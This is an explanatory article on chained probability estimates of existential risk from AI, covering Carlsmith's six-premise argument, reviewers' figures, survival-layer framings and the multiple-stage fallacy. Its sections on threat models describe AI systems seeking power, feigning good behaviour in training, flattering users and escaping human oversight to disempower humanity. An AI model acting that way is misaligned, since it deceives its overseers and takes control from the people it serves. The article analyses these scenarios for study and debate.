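# Can chained subjective probabilities support confident claims of existential risk from AI?

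## What is a chained probability estimate, and what makes a claim about existential risk confident?

A chained probability estimate is a number reached by splitting an uncertain claim into successive steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones hold, and multiplying those probabilities. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use such estimates when they argue about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They have no past cases to count, so they rely on judgement for the probability of each step. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in the scholarly overview *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which brings deep uncertainty. People disagree about how much a number built from judgements can show.

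### Credences and the chain rule

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a claim, whether or not frequency data support it. A meteorologist who gives rain a probability of 0.7 can draw on thousands of similar days. A juror who gives a defendant's guilt a probability of 0.7 has no such data, but she means that she finds guilt as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with seven red balls and three white ones. The same rules apply to both numbers, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, and that a claim can't be less probable than a narrower claim that implies it.

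A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A): among the cases where A holds, it is the share where B holds too. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as one claim and adding C in the same way gives the chain rule for three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

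The rule is exact, and it extends to any number of steps.

Suppose a woman wants to take the evening ferry. She must leave work by five, her bus must then reach the harbour in time, and the ferry must sail. She estimates a probability of 0.8 that she leaves by five, 0.7 that the bus arrives in time if she does, and 0.9 that the ferry sails if both of those happen. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so by her estimates she has about an even chance of crossing, even though each step is likely. In 1,000 such evenings, she would leave on time on 800, reach the harbour in time on 560 of those, and cross on 504.

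The condition in each step affects the result. Storms block the coast road and also keep the ferry in port, so the ferry is more likely to sail when the bus is on time. If the ferry sails on only 80% of all evenings and she uses that figure for the last step, she gets 0.448, which is too low. The product also covers only one route. If a colleague would sometimes drive her to the harbour after she missed the bus, her chance of reaching the island is higher than 0.504. Similarly, a chain that describes one path to an AI catastrophe gives a lower bound on the total probability of catastrophe, and the total is higher if other paths exist.

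### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) informally means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and says the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized it. L'Express defines it as the probability that AI exterminates humanity, which is narrower than what many people mean by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, defines existential risk to include extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. It classes a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic rather than existential if humanity could eventually recover.

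Extinction, takeover and disempowerment are different events. Extinction means that no humans remain. Takeover means that AI systems govern the world. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, either through a takeover or by handing over one decision after another without any seizure of power. A takeover could leave people alive, and extinction could happen without a takeover if people used AI to design a pathogen, so a person's estimate for extinction may be higher or lower than their estimate for takeover. Their estimate for extinction cannot exceed their estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, and their estimate for any event by 2030 cannot exceed their estimate for the same event by 2100.

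Public estimates of AI risk seldom refer to the same event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6, the subject of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), is for existential catastrophe from all causes within 100 years. Because the events differ, these numbers alone don't show which of the three men is most worried about AI.

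A figure may also depend on a condition. Amodei has since resisted giving a single number. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he objects that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could be higher than the quoted odds on the wrong one. These are conditional probabilities, and a single number is their average, weighted by how likely each path is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% if the industry slows down and 20% if it does not, and thinks the two paths are equally likely. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Someone who warns of a 20% risk "if nothing changes" may hold exactly the same views.

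### The statements of September 2026

These distinctions became a public matter in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining (the first large stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. In the post that spread furthest, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same. It reported that what was new was the post's reach, which passed 100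 million views, and a more receptive political climate.

Coxon's sentence gives a deadline but no probability, and it describes what other people believe. Hubinger gives his own probability that all humans will die by around 2036. His figure, ">10%", is a lower limit, so it is compatible with both 11% and 60%. A colleague, Samuel Marks, included a still wider range of outcomes. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes him as saying that developers think AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

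Reporters soon conflated the statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline, although the article itself credits Hubinger and says "within the next decade". Scripps News, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reversed Hubinger's figure, reporting it as under 10%.

Coxon does seem to have given his own estimate a few days later. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies do not get things in check. TMZ paraphrased him, so the exact wording of the condition is uncertain. L'Express also gives his timeframe as ten years, so the evidence favours that period for his 10% estimate. "The end of the decade" belongs to the belief he attributed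 to others. LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'* quotes him making the same attribution in a radio interview, saying that "some researchers" believe it could happen that soon.

Elsewhere Coxon used words instead of numbers, and he described different events on different occasions. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that he told the BBC that, without a slowdown, there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die in the immediate future. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he spoke to the Wall Street Journal of things being out of control by the end of 2027. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that, on the industry's present course, loss of control was probable and could possibly lead to extinction; Boursorama's *Intelligence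 artificielle* (2026) gives the remark in French translation. That testimony describes a chain of two steps, whose combined probability would be the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance of extinction given that loss, but he supplied neither figure.

The two deadlines make a considerable difference. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk within ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean nearly 22% within ten years. Hubinger's estimate of the yearly risk is probably not constant. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from current models low and said he worried about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from systems that improve themselves. How much of his figure falls before 2031 depends on when he expects such systems.

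Some of the published numbers conflict however their terms are defined. In a Financial Times column that month, the economist Tim Harford cited the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project that includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. That forecast is inconsistent with Hubinger's, because AI killing everyone by 2036 can't be more likely than AI killing a billion people by 2050.

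### Three meanings of confidence

People call a claim about AI risk confident when its probability is close to 0 or 1, when its author doesn't expect new evidence to change that probability much, or when its author is ready to act on it. Claims often meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

People on both sides of the debate make claims near the ends of the probability scale. L'Express mentions 100% among the figures in circulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers that they did not need to worry about AI doing so by 2030. He accepts that AI carries many real risks, so his confidence is limited to that outcome and that date.

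A middling probability estimate may be firm or loose, depending on how much new evidence would change it. Philosophers call this firmness resilience. An insurer with decades of claims data may put the yearly chance of a burglary in a district at 5% and expect next month's claims to barely change that estimate. A newcomer may also guess 5%, then move to 15% after talking to one neighbour. Hinton's recent estimate is loose. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he told the BBC 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. He was firmer about the lower end, calling it very foolish to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. Axios observes that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety alarm.

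How ready people are to act on a risk depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A passenger who hears that a plane has a one-in-ten chance of crashing will stay on the ground, even though she thinks it will probably land. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Zeteo quotes, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of humanity surviving. This shows how much he values reducing the risk, but not how large he thinks the risk is. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that he did not know his probabilities of literal extinction, and in the same post called the pace of development terrifying. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, as he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His leaving then is good evidence that he is sincere, but only weak evidence for any particular percentage.

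A firm "5%" and a claim of near-certain doom therefore need different support. Someone who states a firm 5% needs reasons for rejecting 1% and 20% but can have real doubts about every step, while someone who states 95% must have almost no doubt about any of them. The table shows how probable each step must be for the product to reach a given value, if all steps are equally likely given the earlier ones. The six-step case matches the number of steps in a well-known argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

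| Final probability | Each of three steps | Each of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 46% |
| 5% | 37% | 61% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% |
| 50% | 79% | 89% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The six-step values are sixth roots of the final probability, about 0.991 for 0.95 and about 0.61 for 0.05. A final probability of 95% leaves five percentage points of doubt for the whole argument, or less than one point for each step. Six steps at 90% each, which most people would call strong, multiply to 53%. The limit also applies when the steps are unequal, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If one step is at 80%, the chain is at most 80% even if the other five are certain. Anyone defending 95% overall must either support every step to about the standard in the table or show that other routes to catastrophe make up the difference.

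If one step in a chain has a probability of 1%, the whole chain cannot exceed 1%, however likely the other steps are. Six steps at 46% each also multiply to about 1%, so moderate doubt about every step can produce a number that looks like a confident dismissal. But a low product shows only that the route described by the chain is unlikely. A person who denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030 needs either strong evidence against every route, such as evidence that no system able to do it will exist by then, or an estimate for each route low enough that their sum is still small.

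## How do arguments about AI turn a chain of judgements into a number?

The best-known chained estimate of AI risk comes from Carlsmith (2021). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses six steps to estimate how likely AI systems are to escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks, mainly hoping to give people who disagree a common set of claims to argue about. Others have since put their own numbers on the same steps or divided the question differently, and their answers range from almost zero to near-certainty.

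### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The list below paraphrases his premises about the period up to 2070 and gives the probability he assigns to each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

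1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People have strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
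5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The partial products give a 21% chance that the first three premises all hold, a 13.5% chance that AI systems go on to do a trillion dollars of damage, and a 5.4% chance that humanity loses power.

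Carlsmith bases his timelines figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He doesn't argue for the figure in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want done. He thinks they might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. He assigns 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems perform most of these tasks instead.

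He finds alignment difficulty the hardest to think about. Current training methods select systems for good measured behaviour but don't directly control or reveal their objectives, and a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is. But a system with imperfect objectives only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and its owners can limit both those situations and its abilities. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and he expects regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make companies wary of systems they don't trust. He settles on 40%.

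If alignment is that difficult, Carlsmith thinks serious failures become much more likely, because some developers will deploy risky systems and their competitors will feel pressure to follow. He leaves a 35% chance that such failures don't happen, mostly because of warning shots (smaller accidents that alert people in time), limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake. Such a mistake would still fall far short of ending human control. Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he thinks people might still contain the systems after that much damage. But a world that had let things go so far would be in poor shape to recover, so he puts the chance of disempowerment at 40%. He admits he has thought little about the final 95%, which reflects his view that an unintended and permanent loss of human power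 would very probably ruin most of the future's value.

He asks readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because someone might build a dangerous system without a strong incentive, for example out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

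An appendix restates the argument in three premises: 65% that APS systems become possible, 35% that aligning them is much harder, and 20% that they then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%, but this is weak evidence that the estimate is robust, because Carlsmith chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones and says he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

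In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note in the report gives the new total but no new figures for the premises. Even certainty about timelines would raise the original product only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

Some readers thought the original 5% figure was too confident. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one pointed out that it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Critics also suspected a multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability. Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that not splitting a claim up can hide how many separate things must be true for it to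 hold.

### How other people rate the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the draft and give their own figures. Nine of them put a usable number on every premise: the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, the AI researchers Neel Nanda, Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an anonymous software engineer. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments on questions that resolve within months or a few years. In the table, "stated total" is the overall probability each person or group gave, which didn't have to equal the product of their numbers for the premises.

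| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
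| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

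Nate Soares gave the highest total of the twelve, about 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the risk is at least 5% but called that number much too low. He rearranged the argument and multiplied 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for a catastrophe once such systems are in use. His total is nearly four million times Thorstad's.

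Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree most about two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's, and those two premises account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

The other eight reviewers in the table show a milder version of the same pattern. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so we can divide the spread among the premises. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each contribute about 25% of the variance, timelines 20%, high-impact failures 17%, catastrophe 11% and incentives only 2%. With only eight reviewers, these shares are rough, but the reviewers plainly agreed more about the incentives to build this kind of AI than about whether people can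 control it.

Similar totals can also come from opposite views. The philosopher David Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%. The engineer put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 90% but the chance of high-impact failures at only 10%, trusting people to learn from warning shots. Wallace put them at 10% and 95%. If APS systems appeared next year, Wallace would have to raise his estimate about tenfold, while the engineer's would barely change.

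The superforecasters also differ from Carlsmith in which premises they doubt. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they rated each of the first three premises as more likely than he did. Those three multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his, but the last three multiply to 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his. Disempowerment accounts for the largest part of that gap, at 5% against 40%. Their medians imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and, if it does, only a 5% chance that people fail to stop it.

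The forecasters' stated total of 1% is about five times the product of their medians. The median forecaster on one premise may be a different person from the median forecaster on the next, so multiplying the medians needn't reproduce anyone's view. Some forecasters may also have estimated the total directly. In separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, they gave a 40% chance that it arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, over a much longer period.

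Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to them on questions decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would see less risk than he did. He also regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for less. That objection has limited force here, because using his 95% for that premise would have raised the superforecasters' product only to 0.5%.

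### Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith's premises tell a story of how things go wrong, and a sceptic can attack the story at any point. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this around and ask what would have to save humanity. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
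- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity perishes only if all four layers fail, so the risk is the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The three philosophers calculate this risk for several imaginary people. A "strong optimist" who gives each layer a 90% chance of success gets 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A "moderate optimist" at 50% gets 6.25%, and a "pessimist" at 10% gets 66%. Someone who trusts mainly in alignment, and gives the layers success chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in order, gets 21.6%.

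The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. It puts her chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴). The paper also states that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times higher than the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.

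Cappelen and colleagues argue for taking the risk seriously by challenging each layer. They argue against a technical plateau by citing the money and talent going into AI, the regular improvement of models with more computing power, and the prospect of AI systems improving one another. A ban would need competing states and companies to agree and then keep to the agreement for thousands of years. A serious accident might prompt a ban, as accidents at nuclear plants discouraged new reactors, but they note that people have tolerated other deadly technologies, such as cars. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and control. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail, so even small risks of failure build up over time.

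They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Logically, this is the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's. His catastrophe doesn't happen if any of his premises is false, so his figures describe six layers with success rates of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Anyone whose judgements are consistent gets the same answer from either version, but people's judgements are often inconsistent, and then their answer can depend on which version they hear. For example, a reader who distrusts all detailed stories about the future might give every part of one a 30% chance. If she hears about four steps to destruction, she puts the risk at 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If she hears about four ways to survive, each with a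 30% chance if the earlier ones fail, she puts it at 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is about thirty times higher.

Cappelen and colleagues welcome this shift because it makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive. But it moves the burden of proof without adding evidence. By default, a reader has no more reason to doubt each way of surviving than each step towards destruction. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a different event from Carlsmith. They look ahead a few thousand years instead of to 2070, and they count near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as destruction, but not AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. So the similarity between their 6.25% and his 5% doesn't confirm either figure.

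### The five stages behind 2.6%

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a similar structure in 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He named five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gave each a chance of doing so if the others had failed:

- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
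- 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough by default;
- 70% that more advanced alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't;
- 60% that AI systems reveal dangerous intentions early and people shut them down;
- 20% that even a hostile superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity.

Multiplying the probabilities of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. The two alignment stages lower the total most, and without them it would be 29%. Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist among people who have studied the subject, but he still finds a risk of one in forty appalling.

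Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute of the book's two authors, published a long rebuttal. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the 10% in the first stage covers the whole future and includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms objects to treating a ban as a reason for calm, since MIRI is campaigning for one because it thinks the danger is so great. His objection doesn't make the 10% wrong as a forecast, but it does make the 2.6% a poor guide to what would happen if people went ahead and built superintelligence. Leaving out the first stage gives 2.9% for that question.

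Harms mainly disputes the 70% probability of safety by default. Bentham's Bulldog had supported that figure with the friendliness of existing models and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Harms replies that some models have behaved badly, including Grok and the version of Microsoft's chatbot known as Sydney, and that training on users' approval led OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter them. He thinks today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. In his view, training on approval teaches a model to say what people want to hear, so a model trained by slaveholders would learn to defend slavery. He also thinks there is a less than 70% chance that developers will use the method in any meaningful way to make superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog conceded in conversation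 that current models are better described as not very agentic than as "nice". Harms later conceded that much of his criticism may fail if the blogger meant ordinary alignment methods in general.

Harms also argues that the five stages omit ways for things to go wrong. People could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog himself put 8% on such misuse, in addition to the 2.6%, which brings his total to around 10%. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if nearly all the others were safe. People might surrender control gradually as they try to keep up with AI competitors. These omissions are a stronger objection than a dispute over any single percentage, because they apply even if all five figures are right.

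### Many routes to one outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They argue for this without multiplying probabilities, starting from how training works. Developers reward behaviour, and many different inner drives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to value red barns, but it might equally value smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. A much more intelligent system, they argue, would pursue whatever drives it happened to have, in ways its trainers never saw.

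The authors then argue that it hardly matters which goal the system ends up with, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without humans who might interfere. They also see no need to predict how the system would win. A spectator can be sure that a leading chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves, and they think a contest between humanity and a superintelligence would be just as one-sided. On this view, listing possible methods of attack and assigning each a low probability would miss the point.

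This reasoning makes the outcome robust to doubts about the details, but it still depends on several general claims. Training must fail to produce safe goals, the system must be able to overpower humanity, and nobody must stop it in time. Doubt about any of these claims lowers the final probability, even if many routes lead to the outcome once they all hold. Bentham's Bulldog concentrates on the claim about training. Developers, unlike evolution, choose their training situations deliberately and can add new ones when they see a problem, and he complains that the book offers parables instead of examining such differences. Harms defends the parables as a way to reach newcomers but agrees that the main text doesn't fully explore the differences.

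The deeper disagreement is about how safeguards combine. Bentham's Bulldog and Cappelen and colleagues treat any single safeguard as enough for humanity to survive. Soares argued in his review of Carlsmith that survival requires several things to all go right, and Lifland likewise wanted an analysis of what lasting safety would require. If four independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of working and one is enough, the risk is the chance that all four fail, which is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If humanity needs all four, its chance of survival is 6.25% and the risk is 93.75%, even though the judgement about each safeguard is the same. Which structure is right depends on facts about AI, such as whether a detected failure leaves time to try again.

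Harms concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake. He attributes their pessimism to years of looking for solutions without success, an experience that readers can't get from a short book for the general public. He also distinguishes the book's thesis, which is about what will happen, from any claim that readers ought to assign it a probability above 90%. The argument may therefore explain why its authors are nearly certain, but on his account it doesn't justify the same certainty in someone who knows only the book.

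The table lists the steps of all four arguments. "Yes" in the last column means the author gives reasons, examples or single precedents for the number, but no data or forecasting study that could produce it. Only Carlsmith's figure for timelines has more support than this. Carlsmith's percentages are chances that a step towards catastrophe happens, while those from Cappelen and colleagues and from Bentham's Bulldog are chances that a safeguard works.

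| Argument | Step | Number | Stated evidence | Judgement alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Timelines | 65% | Open Philanthropy's investigations, expert opinion | In part |
| | Incentives | 80% | Usefulness of planning for many tasks | Yes |
| | Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training selects behaviour, not objectives | Yes |
| | High-impact failures | 65% | Competition; weak coordination on climate change | Yes |
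| | Disempowerment | 40% | Size of the gap between damage and total loss of power | Yes |
| | Catastrophe | 95% | Brief ethical argument | Yes |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Technical plateau | 5–90% | Past gains from computing power, investment | Yes (illustrative) |
| | Cultural plateau | 5–90% | Nuclear accidents and other precedents | Yes (illustrative) |
| | Alignment | 5–90% | Conflicts over resources, recorded alignment failures | Yes (illustrative) |
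| | Oversight | 5–90% | Small risks accumulate over time | Yes (illustrative) |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Never built | 10% | Rapid progress and heavy investment | Yes |
| | Safe by default | 70% | Behaviour of current models | Yes |
| | Better methods work | 70% | Developers can test and inspect models | Yes |
| | Shut down in time | 60% | Reaction to the Chernobyl disaster | Yes |
| | Unable to defeat humanity | 20% | The necessary technology may not exist | Yes |
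| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training gives unintended goals | None given | Comparison with evolution | No number |
| | Those goals conflict with human survival | None given | Most goals favour control of resources | No number |
| | Superintelligence wins the conflict | None given | Comparisons with chess and unequal armies | No number |

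## Does splitting an argument into steps distort the answer?

Critics raise two opposite objections to chained arguments. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI string together so many doubtful claims that their conclusion is detached from reality. Yudkowsky thinks that splitting a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look improbable.

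Pinker made his complaint in March 2023, in a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he describes people who start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", until they are no longer drawing on experience. He says each step compounds their ignorance, and that they ignore the countless practical obstacles nobody can foresee. He gives no numbers, but six steps with even odds each would have a joint probability below 2%.

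Yudkowsky objects to that kind of calculation. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an online reference site, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology" that he has never used. Pinker mostly criticises people who accept a long argument without discounting it for its length, while Yudkowsky mostly criticises people who discount it too much. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people allegedly fail to multiply when they should. In ordinary life, success at one stage is often a sign of success at the next, so a habit of not multiplying would often serve people well.

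### Six stages of doom

The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, from the early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

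By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable but says the probabilities for the later stages were wrong. If Trump won the first four, Republican voters probably liked him more than Silver had assumed, so his chance of passing each of the last two was higher than 50%. Probabilities of about 80% and 90% would have matched the markets.

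Silver certainly knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. But people find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprising event. His later forecasts fit this explanation. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver gave Trump 12% or 13% in early January. Four stages remained, starting with the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, and even chances at each would have given 6%. Silver seems to have changed his mind more after watching Trump survive the autumn than he had when imagining it.

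The forecast also illustrates the two other parts of the fallacy. People are reluctant to give high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product, even when success at that stage is nearly certain. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never happened.

Silver himself instead mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and he thought there were too few comparable candidates to justify so low a number. In a passage quoted in the discussion thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he says that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He had found six to eight earlier candidates like Trump, all of whom lost. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5%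 after six and 10% after eight.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that such a correction was worth much. He thought it only looked rigorous, and suspected that Silver would never have made it if Trump had lost. One of Wang's readers noted that about sixteen candidates were running, so Silver could equally have started from 1 in 16 and ended up near his original number. Silver's critics also knew the result when they explained his mistake, and one surprising nomination can't show how often multiplying stages misleads people.

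### One unknown behind every step

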